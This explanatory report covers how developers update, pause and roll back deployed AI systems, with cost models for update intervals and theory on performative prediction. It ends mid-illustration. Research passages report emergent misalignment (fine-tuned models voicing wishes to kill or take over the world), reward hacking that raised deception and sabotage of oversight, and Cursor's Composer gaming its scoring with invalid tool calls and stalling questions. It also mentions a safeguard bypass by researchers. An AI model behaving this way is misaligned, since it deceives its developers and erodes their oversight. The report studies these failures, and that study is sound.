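# When and how to update, pause and roll back deployed AI systems

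## What counts as an update, a pause or a rollback?

Developers keep changing AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, adjust the filters around it, and sometimes go back to an earlier version. In 2024 the leading developers released only a handful of new general-purpose models but made hundreds of updates to them, according to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an analysis by the Future Society, a civil-society group. Some updates go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

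Every developer has to choose a pace. Slow updating leaves known faults in place. Fast updating brings in unknown ones.

### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed AI system consists of a model and a good deal of software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a huge body of text and then usually in two further ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that scored well.

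New weights are slow to make, and their side effects are hard to foresee. Rolling back to old weights is mechanically simple if the developer has kept the file and has machines free to run it. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

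The system prompt is a written instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can edit it without retraining the model, and can undo the edit by pasting the old text back. OpenAI used a system-prompt update in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Numerical settings are just as easy to restore once someone notices an error. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at the Standard and Light settings, and mistakenly shortened it at the Extended setting too. It corrected the Extended setting on 4 February.

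Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Retraining one takes more work than editing a prompt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Because the classifier is a separate program, the developer can reinstate an old version without changing the main model, but this reopens any gap in protection that the new version had closed.

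A router decides which of several models answers a request. Changing it can be as simple as changing a rule, but the rule may depend on other layers. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's router was sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models. In October, OpenAI trained the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations and began routing them there. If OpenAI had later restored the old weights of GPT-5 Instant without also changing the router back, people in distress would have reached a model without that training.

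Tools are functions that the model can call, such as web search or file editing. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 customers of one of its services for building agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) have been able to replace the list of tools in a running session, and some of the replacements take effect at the model's next step. Customers can restore the old list the same way, but this doesn't undo what the model did with a tool in the meantime, such as deleting a file.

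Memory covers what a system stores about a user between conversations and the summaries it makes of a long session so it can keep working. Developers also change how memory works. OpenAI switched the agent service to making these summaries in the background by default, also on 30 October. Rollback is least certain for memory, because the old software cannot recover notes that the new software has overwritten unless someone kept a copy.

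The last component is the serving software, which turns a request into computation on the developer's machines. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. Results from image tests run during those three days reflected the bug as well as the model.

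### Snapshots and moving aliases

Firms that build products on another developer's model send requests to it and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes a model name, which may refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that the customer can keep using, or to a moving alias, whose underlying version changes while the name stays the same. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` switched versions on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

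A model name's format is a poor guide to whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Up to its 4.5 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and offered the undated form as an alias. From 4.6 onwards, the undated name is itself the snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that this name is an alias. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the short name `fable` has at times meant Fable 5.1 for most users and Fable 5 for those connected through a particular company gateway, according to the tool's documentation.

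A developer can also change which model customers get when they request a numbered version. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it answered every API request for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight weeks after 3.7 Flash came out, customers who had specified it got a different model without changing anything themselves. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a customer's fine-tuned variant of an OpenAI model keeps running only until the company deprecates (phases out) the base model.

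### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The weights of the models in these examples don't change between releases, however many people talk to them. Anthropic guarantees this for each model ID. If a model seems to have learned about a user, that information is stored in the memory layer.

In continual learning, by contrast, the system keeps adjusting its model after deployment, from new data or from use. The developer may set limits to this in advance, and *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act makes room for such planned changes. The paper also distinguishes changes in how one system behaves over time from differences between copies of what looks like the same system. Copies may behave differently on the same day because each site has its own data or update schedule, so two hospitals that buy identical software could be running different systems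 a year later.

A frozen model has a clear previous version, but a continually learning system has a new version after every adjustment. Rolling it back means choosing a saved version and losing whatever the system has learned since, good and bad. New learning can also overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots keep a fixed core while separate skill modules change, each with its own version number. In a test of this design on a simulated robot over six rounds of upgrades, rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases where a new module's behaviour drifted after activation. The simulation covered only one kind of task, but it suggests that rollback can fail about one time in five even in a system designed for it.

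### The terms

An *update* is any change to any layer of a deployed AI system that can alter the system's behaviour. Ferrario and Hatherley use nearly the same definition. They count retraining and changes to thresholds, interfaces and human oversight, as long as the change can affect the outputs or what the outputs mean to a user. Much of what developers announce is not an update in this sense. For example, OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 did not change the model's behaviour. A revision of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, becomes an update only when the company trains or instructs a model accordingly.

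A *rollback* returns a deployed system to an earlier version. To *fix forward* is to leave the new version running and repair it with another update. OpenAI did some of each in August 2025, after users objected to GPT-5. It brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users and said it had repaired GPT-5's faulty router (Fortune, 2025).

A *pause* is a temporary stop to training, release or use, with the intention to resume. *Withdrawal* ends access to a model already released, by the developer's choice or by order. It need not cover every channel. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API. A withdrawal differs from a pause in use only in intention, which outsiders cannot always see. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic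 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts, but until then its users could not have known whether the shutdown was a pause or a withdrawal.

### Two hard cases

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained during the suspension. The controls had followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often in ordinary coding work. The company does not mention any change to the model's weights. Does adding a classifier count as an update if the weights stay the same?

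Changing the safeguards around a model counts as an update to the system, even if the version name stays the same. Anthropic treats classifiers as part of the infrastructure around a model, and says that changes to this infrastructure occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. That is probably right for many such changes, but some have large effects. In August 2026 the company retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model fell by about 85 per cent. The starting level was unusually high, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but the difference would still be significant to a medical student. Safeguards can even determine who may use a system, which is a stronger reason to treat them as part of it. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards,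 and Anthropic at first released it only to a small group of trusted partners.

Such an update can be hard for users to detect. Anthropic at first made Fable 5 give weaker help with developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the limit visible, as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

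The looser biology classifier from August gave users back some of what the first one had blocked. It was not a rollback, because Anthropic had built a new classifier rather than reinstating an earlier system.

The other hard case is a router that sends some requests to an older model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at Fable 5's launch, developers could send requests that its classifiers blocked to the older Opus 4.8. This fallback is part of how the current version works, not a rollback, because Fable 5 is still deployed and may well answer the user's next question. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, similarly described his company's safety routing as a temporary switch that works message by message, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Introducing the fallback rule was an update. Later making Opus 5 the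 fallback for biology was also an update, because the same blocked question then went to a different model.

If a developer sent every request to the older model until further notice, though, that would be a rollback, regardless of the product's name. A change is a rollback if a standing decision moves a group of users back to an older model for all their requests.

One case from December 2025 falls between an update and a rollback. OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* calls this a rollback, which is fair for the router, since these users were again without automatic switching. But the model that now answered them belonged to OpenAI's newest series. It therefore makes sense to speak of rolling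 back one layer of a system, as long as the layer is specified.

### Who has to coordinate with whom

Changing or stopping a system often involves more than one decision, because the same model may run in many places at once. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July 2026, but customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable access there. Coordinating the copies of a model means deciding whether they change together and, if not, how long they may differ.

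A developer also has to coordinate with downstream developers, the firms and people whose products run on its model. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which plans tasks and writes code, with a version whose built-in tools had new names and input formats. Customers who ran the agent on Google's machines and read only its final text had to change one line of code. Those who ran the tools on their own machines had to adapt their programs before the old version's planned shutdown on 5 October, 18 days after the release.

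Competing developers are the hardest to coordinate, since each may lose customers by stopping alone. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The partners also plan to agree on how developers should respond to each score. So far, Anthropic has made a commitment only for itself, promising to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

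## How often should a single system be updated?

A developer that only has to consider its own system can release small changes every few hours or combine them into a large release every few months. The choice depends on known and unknown faults, how quickly the training data goes out of date, and how much staff time each new version takes to test.

### What waiting costs

A language model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff date. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) measured how accuracy changes as questions move towards and past this date. They used language models to turn daily news articles into about 31,500 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024, such as what the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone would be as of May 2024. Over the five years, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on true-or-false questions, where random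 guessing would average 50 per cent. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent.

Accuracy often fell faster after the training cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped by about 4 per cent a year before its April 2023 cutoff and by about 19 per cent a year afterwards, although its accuracy on true-or-false questions declined more slowly after the cutoff than before. The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much retraining would help, because questions about events before the cutoff test memory, while questions about later events test forecasting, which is harder for any model, even a newly trained one.

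Giving the model search results along with the question is a cheaper remedy than retraining. When Dai and colleagues supplied up to five news articles, recent articles helped, but accuracy still declined over time. When given the article that contained the answer, most models were around 90 per cent accurate, but their accuracy still declined slightly. Dai and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of current language becomes outdated along with its facts. They also suspect that text from before September 2021 is over-represented in many training sets. If so, retraining on a similar mixture would recover less accuracy than a developer might hope.

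*TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of notable world events, found that models' accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped markedly for 2023 to 2025, in line with their cutoffs. Models can also get older material wrong when the right answer has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed with new evidence. The models often gave the outdated answer, because most of the training text is older literature. The same paper cites evidence that newer models, though more capable, often lose accuracy faster on questions about the future. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily allow a longer interval between updates.

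*Test of Time* (2025) examined eight frontier models over 26 months. Accuracy did not fall after the training cutoff on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, but it did fall on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. This is likely because exact recall ages faster than the ability to reason about a new text. If so, a tool for summarising documents can go longer without an update than a medical reference.

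Known faults differ from drift because they do harm at the full rate from the start. The thinking-time setting that OpenAI shortened by mistake in January 2026 stayed wrong for 25 days, while its image-encoding bug in September lasted three. How long a fault lasts depends on how quickly the developer notices it and how soon it can release a repair, and a shorter update cycle speeds up only the repair. Systematic figures on how long developers leave known faults open are hard to find, so estimates of this harm are largely guesswork.

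### Forgetting

Retraining on new text also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it learned before. Larger changes to the weights let the model learn new material faster but make it forget more of the old. Researchers call this tradeoff the stability-plasticity dilemma.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off over an unusually long series of updates. They divided a large archive of web pages into 114 monthly batches, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first batch and then updated it once with each later batch. For comparison, they retrained models from scratch about every two years. They scored every model on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The benchmark was a model trained from scratch on all the batches together.

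With plain monthly updating, the model's perplexity was about 1 per cent lower than the yardstick's on text from the month it had just learned, but about 8.5 per cent higher on text from earlier months. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data into each new round of training. Li and colleagues spent half of each month's training on older batches and gradually reduced the size of the changes to the weights. This almost removed the deficit on old text, but left the model about 1.6 per cent worse than the yardstick on current text.

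The models retrained every two years were about as good on old text but 3.8 per cent worse than the yardstick on current text, partly because each one stayed in use until the next was ready. They also took 2.6 times as much computing in total. This is fairly strong evidence that frequent updating need not cause forgetting, though this result depends on the training budget. When Li and colleagues halved the monthly model's training, it did worse on both old and current text than the models retrained every two years.

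How much old data to replay depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, but it hurt with PyTorch, which dates from 2016, because many of the replayed pages were written before PyTorch existed. General facts needed less replay. Even without it, the model's performance on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's pages, perhaps because later pages repeated the same facts.

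Li and colleagues tested small models, with at most 3 billion weights, that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The results therefore don't show whether a model's safety behaviour would survive 113 updates.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Safety behaviour can also change suddenly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Some answers, for example, expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

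Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure for how often this happened, 20 per cent of answers, comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still alarming for a change that was only supposed to affect code.

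Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions of each kind, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every case, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

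Their explanation is that a model picks up many characters from its original training text, some of them villainous or sarcastic. Training on bad advice strengthens the internal patterns that represent such characters, and these patterns affect answers on every subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in four models with public weights. Artificially strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had behaved well, and weakening them brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

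Few developers would knowingly train on thousands of wrong answers, so it matters how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but for code, 75 per cent of the examples had to be bad. Ordinary quality control should keep bad data well below either level.

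A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to score well without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It was more prone to deception and to sabotaging human oversight, but it showed no misalignment on their main test, so a developer that checked only for the original symptoms would have passed it.

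Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, on GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Of the open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights each, so a developer that tests an update on a small model to save money could miss the effect. The comparison also leaves out any damage that fine-tuning does regardless of content, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that even training on secure code lowered alignment somewhat.

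The damage may be easy to repair once someone finds it. Wang and colleagues took a model that was misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to repair.

### A simple model of the interval

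This calculation uses invented numbers to show how these costs combine. The costs could be measured in dollars or in any unit of harm.

Suppose each update costs A, which covers testing and the expected cost of a failure. Between updates, the harm from staleness grows by d a day each day. If the developer updates every T days, the cost of updating is A/T per day. Staleness harm starts at zero after each update and reaches dT just before the next, so it averages dT/2. The total cost per day is

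A/T + dT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2A/d).

Suppose d is 1, testing costs 10 per update, and each update has a 4 per cent chance of a failure that costs 1,000. The expected cost of failure is then 40 per update, so A is 50, the best interval is 10 days, and the total cost is 10 a day.

If the developer can roll back quickly and this reduces the cost of a failure to 100, A falls to 14, the best interval to about 5.3 days and the total cost to about 5.3 a day. Quick rollback therefore makes more frequent updates worthwhile, provided it works when needed.

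The interval needn't be exact. In the first example, updating every 5 days or every 20 days costs 12.5 a day, only a quarter more than the minimum. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in A and d change the best interval less than proportionally. If search results supply most of the recent facts and cut d to a quarter of its value, the best interval only doubles, from 10 to 20 days.

The formula applies to drift, but a serious known fault should not wait for the next scheduled update. Suppose staff find a fault two days into a ten-day cycle, and it does 10 units of harm a day. Waiting eight days for the next release would do 80 units of harm, while an extra update costs the equivalent of 50, so the developer should release the repair at once.

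A also differs between layers of a system. Safety classifiers usually cost less to retrain and test than the main model, so a developer can reasonably update them more often. A system prompt is even easier to edit, but a bad edit can do as much damage as bad weights, so its A may be larger than it seems.

### When the drift is not steady

In practice a developer doesn't know d, and drift comes in bursts. A common approach is to retrain whenever an alarm detects a change in the incoming data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be wasteful because it ignores the cost of retraining.

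They calculate the total cost of a schedule by multiplying the number of retrainings by a cost ratio, α, and adding the errors made along the way. α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. Their own method forecasts the errors of present and future models from a few past ones, then compares pessimistic estimates of the costs of retraining and of keeping the current model.

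One of their tests used electricity price data from New South Wales. With perfect hindsight, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap (α = 0.1) and never when it was expensive (α = 0.9). A standard drift alarm retrained once on average in both cases, which was too seldom in the first and too often in the second. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average in the cheap case and 0.1 times in the expensive one, and its total cost was about 9 per cent and 18 per cent below the alarm's, respectively.

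Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over n periods. The limit is n − √(α/L), where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the harm of a period in which every answer is wrong, and L is the most that one further period of data can change the error rate. Over twelve months, with an L of one percentage point, the limit drops below one when α exceeds 1.21, so above that value the developer should not retrain the model that year.

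How often to update a system also depends on what its users ask. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines the harm from a stale model by the queries the model actually receives, so retraining helps little if the data have changed only in an area nobody asks about. For a chatbot, this suggests measuring drift on a sample of real conversations instead of on the news in general.

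These experiments used small prediction models and image classifiers, so the exact savings won't carry over to a frontier model, but how often to retrain should still depend on the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues give large language models and systems that need extensive validation as examples where retraining is expensive.

### Does a bigger update carry more risk?

The simple model assumes a 4 per cent risk of failure for each update, whether it contains one day's changes or a month's. That assumption is the main reason to wait, since fewer updates then mean fewer failures.

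Suppose instead that risk grows in proportion to the change accumulated since the last update, and still reaches 4 per cent after ten days. Each day of accumulated change then adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, or an expected cost of 4. This daily cost is the same however the developer groups the changes, so only the testing cost is a reason to wait, and the best interval falls to about 4.5 days. If risk grows faster than in proportion, waiting raises the expected daily cost from risk. For example, if risk rises with the square of the interval, the best interval is about 3.3 days.

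| How failure risk behaves | Best interval | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% per update, whatever its size | 10 days | 10 |
| In proportion to accumulated change | 4.5 days | 8.5 |
| With the square of accumulated change | 3.3 days | 6 |

The experiments on emergent misalignment give some evidence about which row of the table is closest to the truth, because Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. Models trained on insecure code had learned on average 93 per cent of the task before they showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it with at least 90 per cent of the task learned. This resembles the last row of the table, where there is little harm at first and then a sharp rise.

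By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. Stopping early never preserved 90 per cent of the task learning. The content of the data was dangerous almost from the start of training, so small updates would have offered little protection.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long, but their medical results make that too strong as a general claim. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add another reason for doubt. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. The two papers are compatible, because a developer that stops early accepts a slightly worse fit. That developer may therefore lose some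 of the improvement the update was meant to deliver.

Splitting a change into smaller releases also doesn't prevent misalignment by itself. If each release continues training from the last, ten small updates can move the weights as far as one large update, and the misalignment will appear at about the same point. Smaller releases help only if a test between them catches the problem and the developer then stops updating.

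Ordinary tests may not catch misalignment in time. When Wang and colleagues made only 5 per cent of the training data malicious or wrong, the model still scored zero on their misalignment test, even though an internal pattern they call the toxic persona had already become clearly more active. A series of small updates could therefore pass every behavioural test while the problem builds up. Measuring such patterns might give an earlier warning, but Wang and colleagues knew what to look for, and a developer checking a routine update would not.

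A developer that starts updating more often may also be tempted to keep its old testing budget. In the example, testing every 10 days costs 1 a day, and testing every 4.5 days costs about 2.2. If the developer moves to the shorter interval on the old budget, each update gets less than half the testing, and the advantage of small updates may disappear.

### Updating every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published the most detailed account of very fast updating. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model by reinforcement learning on whether users accept its suggestions.

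In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show no suggestion when p is lower.

The method requires frequent releases because its mathematics holds only for data produced by the version being trained. After each change, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most language model providers, which release a new model every few months.

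The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the gain was that they saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores and uses those scores to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no test shows it doing clearly worse than the previous one.

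Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking. One arose because Cursor at first threw away training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Invalid calls therefore never counted against Composer, and it learned to make them when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures.

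The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's score depended on its edits, and asking the user a question carried no penalty. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and its rate of editing fell. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the scoring.

Frequent updates make this kind of gradual decline easy to miss. A system updated every five hours changes about 34 times a week. If each update lowered the editing rate by 0.5 per cent, no single comparison with the previous version would look alarming, but after a week the rate would be down by about 15 per cent. A developer on this schedule should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed baseline version from weeks before.

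Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to fool them works like a bug report. That is plausible for faults that users notice. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may take months to surface. A user who keeps insecure code because it seems to work gives the model a good score for it. In principle, live training could then reward the kind of answer that Betley and colleagues used to cause emergent misalignment. Cursor's posts don't describe this happening, but the tests before each release would have to check for it, because users' reactions would not reveal it. Users also adapt to the model, so the data shift as the model changes.

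Cursor doesn't make every change this way. It released Composer 2.5 as a separate model, built on the same open model as Composer 2 but with harder training tasks and new training methods. GitHub has improved a similar Copilot feature, which predicts the next edit, through several major releases. A developer can run both schedules at once. The fast one suits small corrections that users judge within the hour. New training methods need longer tests because their faults may take longer to appear.

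## Should systems that affect one another update together or in turn?

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions to Composer, so each version helps produce the data for the next. Many systems also change the data that other systems learn from. Two traffic apps send drivers onto the same roads, and several trading programs move the same prices. In such cases, updates that are sound by themselves can cause trouble if they are badly timed relative to one another.

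### A system that changes its own data

If a traffic app predicts a short journey, more drivers take the route and the journey gets longer. Suppose the usual time is 30 minutes. Each minute the app predicts below 30 adds half a minute to the real journey, and each minute above 30 takes half a minute off. The app first predicts 20 minutes, and the journey takes 35. After retraining, it predicts 35, so fewer drivers take the route and the journey takes 27.5 minutes. The next two rounds give 31.25 and about 29.4 minutes, and the predictions settle at 30.

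If each minute adds 1.2 minutes instead, the journeys take 42 minutes, then 15.6, then about 47, and each retraining makes the predictions worse.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their basic procedure, the developer releases a model, collects the resulting data, fits the next model to those data as well as possible, and repeats. Whether this converges depends on three quantities.

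The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance to measure how far apart two sets of data are. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to travel to form the other. In the traffic example, ε is first 0.5 and then 1.2.

The other two quantities describe the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. One can picture it as a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. Strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum upward curvature. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope changes when the weights or the data change.

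Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. When the weights move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then shifts by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one, multiplying the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the traffic example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1. The threshold is therefore 1, so retraining settles when ε is 0.5 and fails when ε is 1.2.

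Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining never settles because one of the conditions fails. In the simplest, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1 with each retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives no guarantee that retraining will settle if any of the conditions fails. The loss of a large neural network isn't a single bowl, so the theorem doesn't cover language models. Retraining them may still settle, but their developers can only find out by observing whether it does.

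A stable model can also be a bad one. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The data then match the prediction, so retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one when the data's sensitivity to the model is low and the loss function is strongly convex, but a developer shouldn't assume that a system works well just because it has stopped changing.

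### How much to learn between releases

The traffic example is adapted from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), which compares two release schedules. In greedy deployment, the developer adjusts the model on one new data point and releases it immediately. In lazy deployment, the developer makes many adjustments between releases, using data from the version currently released. Both methods reach the stable model if ε is below γ/β.

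In simulations, greedy deployment, which releases the model after every update, did better when the model had little effect on its data. Lazy deployment, which makes several updates between releases, did better when the effect was strong, because the model could adapt to one shift before the next release caused another. One simulation used 18,357 borrowers' records and assumed that people would change details such as their number of open credit lines to suit the bank's model. The threshold for ε, which measures the strength of the effect, was about 0.01. Greedy deployment did better with ε at 0.001. With ε at 100, where neither method is certain to settle, lazy deployment was clearly better, and longer gaps between releases improved it further.

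Lazy deployment needs fewer releases than greedy deployment but more data. According to the paper's upper bounds, cutting the error (the squared distance from the stable model) to a tenth takes about ten times as many releases and ten times as much data under greedy deployment. Under a lazy schedule whose gaps grow with the square of the release number, it takes about 3.2 times as many releases but over 30 times as much data. Lazy deployment therefore suits a company with plenty of users and an expensive release process.

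Cursor releases a new version of its Tab model every two hours, which puts it near the greedy end. This is reasonable if Tab's suggestions barely change how people program. If programmers started writing code differently to suit the model, longer gaps between releases would seem better, but Cursor couldn't simply wait, because Tab's training method needs fresh data from the current version.

### Several systems at once

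When several mapping apps forecast traffic on the same roads, every app's forecast affects every app's data. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the convergence result to learners in this situation that all retrain at the same time. In the usual case, where one learner's model affects another only through the data, the paper computes the same ratio as before, εβ/γ, for each learner, but ε now measures how far that learner's data move when any of the models change. Retraining settles if the squares of these ratios add up to less than one.

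A single learner therefore needs a ratio below 1. With four identical learners, each needs a ratio below 0.5, and with a hundred, below 0.1. The condition for the guarantee gets harder to meet as learners join, even if none of them changes its methods.

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners that all predict the same outcome and adjust their models a little in each round, as hedge funds might when forecasting a price that their own trades move. If the adjustments are small enough, the learners converge on the best predictions. But for any fixed adjustment size, there are cases where the learners' combined influence on the outcome is large enough to cause chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until nobody can forecast what the system will do. An adjustment size that is small enough for five funds may therefore be too large when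 there are fifty.

### Three systems sharing a resource

These results are for learners that all update at once. The following illustration, with invented numbers, compares this with taking turns.

Three systems draw on the same resource, such as computing capacity. Whenever a system updates, it sets its demand to 2.6 minus 0.8 times the total demand of the other two. The balance point is a demand of 1 each, since 2.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 1. All three start with a demand of zero.

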